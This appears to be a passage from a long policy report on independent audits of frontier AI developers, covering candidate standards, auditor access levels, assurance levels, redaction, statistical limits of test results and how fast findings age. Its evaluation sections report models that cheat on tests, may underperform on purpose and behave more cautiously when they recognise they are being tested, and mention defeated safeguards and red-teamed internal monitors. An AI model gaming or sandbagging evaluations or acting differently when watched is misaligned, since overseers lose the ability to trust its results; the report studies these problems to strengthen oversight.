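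These audits therefore seem worth having as long as the report separates whether the developer kept its promises from whether the promises were any good. To check the first, auditors should use the version of the framework that was in force when the developer made its decision. Otherwise a company could cross a threshold, then raise it and still pass the audit. Judging the promises themselves requires an outside standard. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) points out that proposals for managing frontier risks often build on both company frameworks and established risk management standards without explaining how the two relate. Comparing them would show where a framework falls short of routine practice in other industries.

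### The main candidates in late 2026

Four documents or families of documents are mentioned most often as possible standards, but none sets a level of danger at which a frontier model fails.

| Candidate | What it covers | What it leaves out | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether a particular model is safe | Yes, for the management system |
| European harmonised standards | Mainly high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act | Most risks specific to frontier models | Yes, for company processes in the first one published |
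| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Advice on identifying, measuring and handling risk | Binding requirements | None |
| AEF-1 | How outside evaluators work | What a model or developer must achieve | Minimum conditions for evaluators only |

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that two international standards bodies published in 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. A company can be certified as meeting the standard, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue certificates. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the audit is still partly circular. The two standards bodies also publish a guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems. According to the AI Standards Hub, the guide leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because they depend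 on the system.

The European standards would carry more legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them, and the European Commission then reviews them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard that the Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a company that follows it has met the matching legal requirements. The responsible committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

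The most advanced of these is EN 18286, on quality management. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* says it is mainly for organisations in any sector that market or operate high-risk systems. EVS, Estonia's standards body, expects it to help companies show compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert says it came into force on October 14, 2026. Coming into force is separate from being listed in the Official Journal, and in June iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) recorded the standard as approved but "Not Harmonized" under the act. The risk management standard matters more for an audit of dangerous capabilities, but CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft out for comment in May.

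The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework, which companies use voluntarily, groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". It deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so nobody can strictly pass or fail it, but an auditor can use it as a checklist of topics. NIST has also proposed a standard on testing AI, which it plans to keep high-level because testing methods are still changing. In February, NIST (2026) said that its AI centre had published draft practices for automated benchmark tests, which are closer to an evaluator's daily work.

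AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's audit standard. SecureBio helped write it and applies it under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom to choose methods, transparent results, and protection of sensitive information. For instance, SecureBio takes no funding that depends on its results, and reports when it had too little access to judge a model properly. It also lists some important protections as additions to AEF-1, such as a set of test questions that it shares with nobody. An evaluator could meet all of AEF-1 and still have no agreed line between a safe model and a dangerous one.

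Governments have started to fill in the technical detail. In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the EU, issued guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It doesn't cover tests of AI agents, tests of safeguards, or how to interpret results, all of which are needed for the rewritten cyber promise above.

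### Whether to standardise now

The case for setting shared standards quickly is that a common test makes it easier to compare developers and harder for them to seek out a lenient test. A company that can choose its own simulated network has a reason to choose one that its model can't break into. Brundage and colleagues warn that loose standards encourage companies to go "opinion shopping" and auditors to cut corners.

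They also warn that rigid standards can turn audits into box-ticking. There are few examples of AI standards written too early, but Manheim and colleagues point out that people once assumed models that only produce text couldn't carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT carried out such projects by linking several copies of a model together. No developer's internal audit had tested for this, and a 2022 audit standard would probably have omitted it too. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the same mismatch in 2026, with systems evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

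A fixed test also gives developers something to train for. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target start to optimise the measure instead of what it stands for. OpenAI had undisclosed access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Manheim and colleagues argue that such access can spoil a test even if nobody trains on the questions, because it can influence which model or method a company selects. To guard against this, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. It also gives developers only summary statistics, so they can't work on individual tasks.

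To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some of their AI standards could skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. The two bodies would then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, but it means that a first edition could go out with faults that somebody had already pointed out.

The choice is easier when the three kinds of standard are considered separately, because they go out of date at different speeds. A rule that an evaluator's pay must not depend on the result will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, so there is little reason to delay audit standards like AEF-1. Management standards also change slowly. Capability thresholds and the tests behind them can go out of date within months, so locking in immature methods would do the most damage there. Brundage and colleagues recommend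 keeping goals stable while practices change, and Kalkar and colleagues would add obligations as methods mature.

Standards should set provisional thresholds with review dates rather than wait for mature methods, because an auditor cannot fail a developer without a threshold. If the threshold's owner misses the review date, the old test should stay in force as a minimum. If it lapsed, developers would have a reason to delay the revision.

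### Who writes the standards

Most people who know how to test frontier models work or have worked for frontier developers, or depend on them for access. A standards committee would probably write bad tests without these people, but if they dominate it, they might write tests that their own companies already pass. This risk of industry capture doesn't require bad faith, because people tend to regard what their company already does as reasonable practice.

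*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) shows how hard it is to separate expertise from interest. In it, the Frontier Model Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, fairly arguing that testing it raises problems that narrower systems do not. The Forum also offered its own reports on its members' practices as material for the guidance. If NIST used these reports without much change, the audited companies would have supplied much of the guidance they are audited against. NIST will also have limited say over the final text, because it plans to hand its draft to outside standards committees and keep no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

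Britain is taking a similar route. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards. The institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements. In Europe, the European Ombudsman has handled a complaint about the transparency of the AI standards process and the mix of experts on the committee. AEF-1 could be biased in a different way, because evaluators helped write its rules for evaluators and have an interest in rules that their own organisations can meet.

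Manheim and colleagues think industry-led standards lack credibility and propose an independent AI Audit Standards Board, citing independent bodies in aviation, nuclear energy, accounting and medicines. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body with a substantial share of its board from outside both the AI and auditing industries, varied funding, and government approval of its standards. They would let several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control it.

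Both proposals would still need developers' knowledge, but would take the final decision away from them. That division seems right. Developers can draft tests, explain how their models work and object that a threshold is unworkable, while people with no stake in the result decide what counts as a pass. Publishing the developers' comments, with reasons for accepting or rejecting each one, would let outsiders see whose comments had changed a threshold.

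Capture can also affect which harms a standard covers. Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans for independent verification focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and give too little attention to everyday uses, such as screening job applicants. They want lawmakers to decide which systems need independent checks, because assessors who chose the risks themselves could build their own priorities into the regime.

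## What auditors must examine and be allowed to see

A good standard does little if the auditor applies it to the wrong model. Frontier developers run many models at once, and an audit of the public chatbot covers only one of them. Brundage and colleagues list others: unfinished versions, research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

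Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making. The audit should cover four kinds of harm: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with important assets, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong with AI. The only entries that fell outside the list involved other kinds of AI or did little damage. This comparison is decent evidence that the list covers harms people have already noticed, but it can't show much about new ones. They also deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills that they leave to AI.

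### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as a finding about all of it. They describe four ways this happens.

An auditor might examine only the best-behaved system. In the summer of 2026, someone could have tested every Claude model on sale, found all the safeguards working, and learned nothing about Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff used. The finding would have been true of the products, but a reader could easily have taken it as an assessment of Anthropic as a whole.

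Settings can also change after the audit. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X for about sixteen hours after an update by its developer, xAI. The company blamed code outside the underlying language model. An auditor could have correctly passed that model a week earlier without foreseeing the messages. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing users between models can also change how a system behaves after an audit.

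Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent became dangerous when US government testers combined them with a way to hijack the AI. Auditors using a checklist that covered the software and the model separately could have passed both.

Finally, a company that protects its product well may still protect its model weights badly. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. According to the indictment, the engineer pasted the material into a note-taking app on a work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account. These files were not weights, but someone could steal weights in a similarly simple way, and testing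 the public chatbot would not reveal that weakness.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it, and may never sell it. Staff may run it with fewer filters and let it edit the company's own code, so even an unreleased model can do damage, such as by leaking data or introducing faults into the next model. An audit that starts when a product launches comes too late to prevent such damage.

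To examine a company's internal use of AI, an auditor needs a list of every model that staff are running, each model's permissions, who approved them, and records of what the model did. The auditor also needs to test the systems that monitor these models. METR, for example, has red-teamed (tried to defeat) the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

It is harder to tell whether the list of models is complete. One approach is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the computing power a company has with the uses it declares. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and its records account for 98% of their use over 90 days. The missing 2% equals 2,000 chips running for the whole period, which could be enough to train or run an unlisted model. The auditor therefore can't rule out much unless the records account for very nearly all of the chips' use.

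Even perfect accounts would miss some dangerous changes. Switching off a safety filter takes almost no computing power, and someone could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying employees who report hidden models or thefts. This seems at least as likely to work as any technical check available in 2026, though only if somebody knows and is willing to talk.

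### What each kind of access can check

*Black-box access* means the auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, as a customer can. It is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard can fail, but it provides only weak evidence that an ability is missing. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, the auditor may not know whether it lacked the skill, refused, or deliberately underperformed. To reduce refusals, auditors ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has little or no safety training.

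Black-box tests also go wrong for ordinary reasons. Brundage and colleagues report that companies have updated models halfway through an evaluation, set very low query limits, and switched to weaker versions without telling anyone when their servers were busy. An auditor could see all 44 attempts at a network fail without knowing that half of them tested the wrong model.

*Gray-box access* adds a partial view of how the system works. The auditor might see the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering, or the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. This helps the auditor explain why a model failed. If a model misread the instructions on all 44 attempts, those failures are very little evidence about its hacking ability, and its reasoning may make the misreading obvious.

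*White-box access* covers the model's weights, its architecture and all of its internal activity. Auditors can use it to calculate which inputs are most likely to defeat a safeguard. They can also train the model a little further to see whether an apparently missing ability returns, so white-box access gives the best support for claims that a model lacks an ability. It can also help them confirm that they tested the model the public uses. Methods for interpreting internal activity are still imperfect, so for now the main benefits are probably stronger attacks and retraining.

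*Outside-the-box access* covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, logs, incident records, internal test results and staff. Auditors need it to check claims about conduct. They can't tell from the weights whether an executive read the test results before approving a release, but they might be able to tell from the approval record, and an interview could reveal whether anyone took the results seriously.

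Auditors need to interview people because documents can be overwhelming. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be no more useful to an auditor than none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said. Someone who works on a system can point auditors to the few records that matter but can also steer them away from those records, so auditors need to choose whom they interview.

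In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone can mislead auditors and do little to explain the failures auditors find. They recommended white-box and outside-the-box access, and suggested ways to provide it without leaking the model's weights, such as secure research environments. Most of their argument has held up, but their recommendations were adopted slowly.

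### What outside assessors received in 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators still had the same access as the public. A few could test models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead. According to Brundage and colleagues, the deepest pilots by private evaluators had included some non-public documents, chains of thought, helpful-only models, written assurances from the company and a single staff interview.

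METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its work with Anthropic is the best documented. For the 2025 pilot review of sabotage risk, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. In March 2026, METR again worked from an unredacted report and other material. METR had more access for the assessment of automated research that it published in November. Its staff saw internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny reported, and conducted far more interviews than in any earlier pilot.

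On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), said the team's six members would have company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

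Access can still vary widely between two reviews of the same company by the same evaluator. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter five days after the announcement, but they had agreed to the work before it and did not have the new access. Anyone who reads "reviewed by METR" needs to know which access terms applied.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. An auditor would state the level alongside the conclusion, so that readers know how much checking supports it. The last column shows when they expected each level to be practical, as of January 2026.

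| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus chains of thought and a few internal documents | Private tests, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | The system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Already possible |
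| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documents, computing records, past incidents and staff from several departments | Rerun some internal tests, attack the safeguards hard, match the tested model to the deployed one | Practice matches policy in the areas sampled, if nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Monitor continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
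| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and physical access to sites | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | The conclusion holds even against a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

The levels differ mostly in what auditors have to take on trust. At level 1, they have to trust nearly everything the company says about itself. At level 2, they gather most of the evidence themselves but assume that their samples are typical. Level 3 depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Level 4 is meant for cases where the parties have strong reasons to distrust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

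Audits that provide more assurance cost more. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even the higher figures are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so skilled people and permission are probably scarcer than money.

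An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditor examined the company, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Companies might well advertise the level as if it were a safety grade, which is a good reason to print the audit's conclusion next to it.

### Has anyone reached level 2?

Among the reviews described here, METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic comes closest to a level 2 audit. Its length, staff interviews and use of internal computing data all fit that level. But it addressed only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR had no access to the unreleased models. A level 2 audit would also have included attacks on the safeguards and a check that the models tested were the ones in use.

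Other assessors have done some of that work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States attacked safeguards before release and got past them. In their accounts of those tests, however, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote much more about the safeguards than about how they decide what to release. Together, outside assessors covered a good part of level 2 in 2025 and 2026, but in separate assessments, often of different models.

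The January forecast was about when level 2 would become practical, not when anyone would complete such an audit. On that reading, it was only slightly early. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would first require investment in ways to protect trade secrets and in standard methods. The October arrangement mostly needed laptops, desks and a company willing to treat outsiders much like its own staff. That suggests getting a company's consent was a bigger obstacle than technology, at least at this level.

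If auditors have access only because the developer agrees to it, the developer can withdraw it. Level 3 gives auditors the authority to examine anything for years, and a developer that can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding hasn't really granted that authority. Legal rights of access could fix this.

### Trade secrets, security and dangerous information

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who sees their information. Details of a training method are very valuable to competitors, and an auditor may work for several of them. Stolen weights can't be recovered. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help somebody build one. Anthropic cites both commercial sensitivity and possible misuse as reasons for showing evidence to evaluators but not the public.

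The best available way to give auditors access to a model's weights is to have them work at the company, on its devices, where they can run tests without taking a copy away. Aerospace, nuclear and intelligence organisations already use secure rooms where visitors hand over their phones before reading sensitive material. Technical methods can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried one with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

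Confidentiality rules can address much of the worry about trade secrets. In February, METR (2026) described its own system, which sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Outside specialists give METR continuing feedback on its security, and METR tests and audits its security at least once a year.

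These rules also limit what evaluators can say. METR asks staff to base comments about a developer on public information and to avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that one company has nothing close to a certain ability. It also warns that confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. That caution is sensible in a casual conversation, but an audit report has to state what the auditor couldn't see, or readers will assume the auditor saw everything that mattered.

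When an audit report contains dangerous details, different readers should get different versions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a lightly redacted version to other employees and relevant government bodies. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

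With these arrangements available, secrecy is a strong reason to limit publication but a much weaker reason to keep auditors out. It is still some reason to restrict access to the weights of the most capable models, because a nonprofit evaluator is unlikely to have the defences of a large AI company, and a spy who can't break into the company may try the evaluator. A developer can fairly insist that auditors examine those weights on its own premises.

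A company may also cite secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. An auditor who can't see the incident records shouldn't report that there were no incidents, and may have to treat the refusal as evidence of a problem. Independent mediators would settle disputes quickly, so that a company couldn't stall until the audit ran out of time.

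### What redaction costs the reader

Redaction prevents readers from weighing the evidence and disagreeing. In November, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be read in more than one way, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

The published evidence supports widely different estimates. Bot Mutiny reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The redacted material may make a figure near two convincing, but the public can't check.

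METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show readers where the gaps are, though METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Redactions show readers that something is missing, but a short summary can look complete even when the company has left out evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no redactions that METR had to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether omitting the rest was appropriate.

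The audited company usually decides what to redact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves this right from the outset has already failed on safety.

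Chiodo's view seems too strong, because some details would help attackers or competitors. But "proprietary" could describe almost anything inside an AI company, including the evidence behind an unfavourable finding. Amodei's rule would prevent Anthropic from redacting the finding, but not the evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration or to a standards body. An auditor who has read both the full and redacted versions can also judge whether the redactions change the overall impression, as METR was able to do in March, when it discussed Anthropic's redactions in its review.

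## What test results can support and how long they stay valid

Even an auditor who can see everything has to draw conclusions from a sample. A test covers a few hundred or a few thousand attempts over a few days, but the claim readers care about, such as "this model's safeguards work", covers whatever millions of people try for as long as the model is in use.

### From a test result to a safety claim

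Suppose testers ask a model 3,000 times for help with cyberattacks, and its safeguards block every request. To conclude that the safeguards work, an auditor has to assume four things:

- The test measures the right thing, which researchers call construct validity. Blocking obvious questions about hacking shows little if real attackers disguise theirs as ordinary programming.
- The testers pushed the model to its real limits. This work is called elicitation, and it includes giving the model good tools and enough time, or attacking its safeguards as hard as a criminal would.
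- The test conditions resemble real use, which is called ecological validity.
- The model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

METR's "time horizon", probably the best-known measure of AI ability, shows how hard it is to measure the right thing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

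The human times are uncertain too. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

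Benchmarks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores from one index to another, but the conversion alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

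Poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, while cheating makes it look stronger. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had an AI read the model's reasoning for signs of either. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and identify many cases of cheating.

### Models that recognise tests

METR's method works only if a model writes down what it is doing, and newer models may do so less. Krywko reported that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is "no longer visible" in newer models.

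In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test questions from ordinary chats in six openly available models. Given one of each, the probe ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time at its best setting for each model, where guessing would score 50%. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that the model had recognized a test. Test questions and ordinary chats also differ in style, so the probe may partly have detected an exam-like tone. Even so, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test.

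Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticizes Anthropic for treating the episode as a footnote. Declining was probably the right decision, because a clean report would have reassured people without much reason.

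Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. When Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its recognition of tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on openly available reasoning models, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had small effects at most. Both findings can be true, because a model might act on a suspicion that it never writes down, and editing its remarks would then change little.

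If a model can recognize that it is being tested, this mainly weakens claims that something is absent, such as "the model does not deceive its overseers". A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can do so, even if it knew it was being tested.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors therefore need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors seem to need both records of real use, which can show whether a model behaves differently outside tests, and constructed tests, which alone can present situations that haven't arisen yet. Auditors with access to a model's internals can also try to switch off its recognition that it is being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language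 Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved in tests as it did with real users. Nobody knows how reliably this works on a model that learned to behave differently by itself.

### What zero failures can establish

Even if all four assumptions hold, a clean result leaves room for failures. Suppose a safeguard fails on a share *p* of requests. As with the 44 attempts at a network, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

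(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A safeguard that fails at that rate would fail 1,000 times in a million uses. The real rate may be lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

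Tests of difficult tasks are much smaller because each run takes hours and costs money. The Last Ones, a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI gave some older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five runs each at the largest budget, and no run completed all 32 steps. The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%, so a model that failed all five could still succeed almost half the time.

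The limit also depends on the trials being independent and representative. If the 3,000 requests are rewordings of 30 basic ones, the auditor may have closer to 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 10%. If the model recognised 90% of the 3,000 requests as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 300 trials are informative and the limit is 1%. An auditor who doesn't know how many requests the model recognised can't calculate a limit.

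The 3/*n* bound may mean very little for deliberate attacks, because attackers search for a request that works and then share it, rather than sending a random sample. A safeguard that fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests might fail nearly every time for anyone who knows the trick. The bound is therefore better suited to accidents, and an auditor testing resistance to attacks has to report how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried.

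Testers can also spoil the calculation by repeating a test until it shows no problems, or by dropping unfavourable runs. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

### Why a result needs its conditions

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but it didn't plant one in Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

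Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate were below 78%, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance. But the rate applies only to the test conditions, several of which made the attack easier.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the abstract states that the results therefore do not reflect public use. The results also don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to defeat the safeguards or steal the model. No security team was watching the network, so the runs can't show whether defenders would have noticed and removed an intruder. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, and it is hard to know how much this helped without repeating the runs. Finally, the GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested in mid-November was a pre-release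 version.

The tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards and with some extra access, can take over a hardened but undefended network by itself. That is alarming, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it does not mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company. The five hours in Constantin's headline was the time for the fastest run, and the median was 15.4 hours.

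When test conditions make a task easier for a model, its successes are weaker evidence of danger and its failures are stronger evidence of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested with its safeguards off and no defenders, so its failures are more informative than failures against a defended network would have been. An audit report should therefore state whether each condition probably made the model look more or less dangerous.

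### How quickly findings age

Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can become too easy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a much weaker network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Less than eight months later, two models could beat Zero Energy every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

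In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2 raised to the power *t*/3.6 over *t* months, or about 10 over a year. So under the yearly audits Illinois will require, a developer's newest model just before an audit may handle tasks ten times as long as the models covered by the previous audit could. With audits every six months the factor is 3.2, and with quarterly audits it is 1.8. Even METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic lasted long enough for horizons to grow by about 60%.

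The trend is more robust than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month estimate, task length grows by a factor of about 8 to 13 each year. But Fithian's uneven scale shows that a tenfold rise in task length is not a tenfold rise in danger, and the trend may not continue.

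An audit schedule based on an older trend could already be too slow. METR's original data gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which implies a 3.3-fold rise in a year. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's estimated doubling time for hacking tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then beat the projections. The change in AISI's estimate increased the implied yearly rise from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

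As models improve, tests also become less able to set an upper limit on their capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted METR's tasks in early 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Replacing such tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

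A finding about an unchanged model can become misleading as attackers discover new techniques and testers learn to draw out more of the model's capabilities. The release of a better model doesn't by itself make the finding invalid.

### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous monitoring

Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the timing of checks to how fast things change.

| When auditors check | What it suits | Main weakness |
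|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates, once or twice a year | Governance, safety culture, security practices | New models may go unexamined for months |
| After an event | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | Someone has to define the event and report it |
| Continuously, by software | Settings, filters, model behaviour, patterns of use | Software covers only what it can measure |

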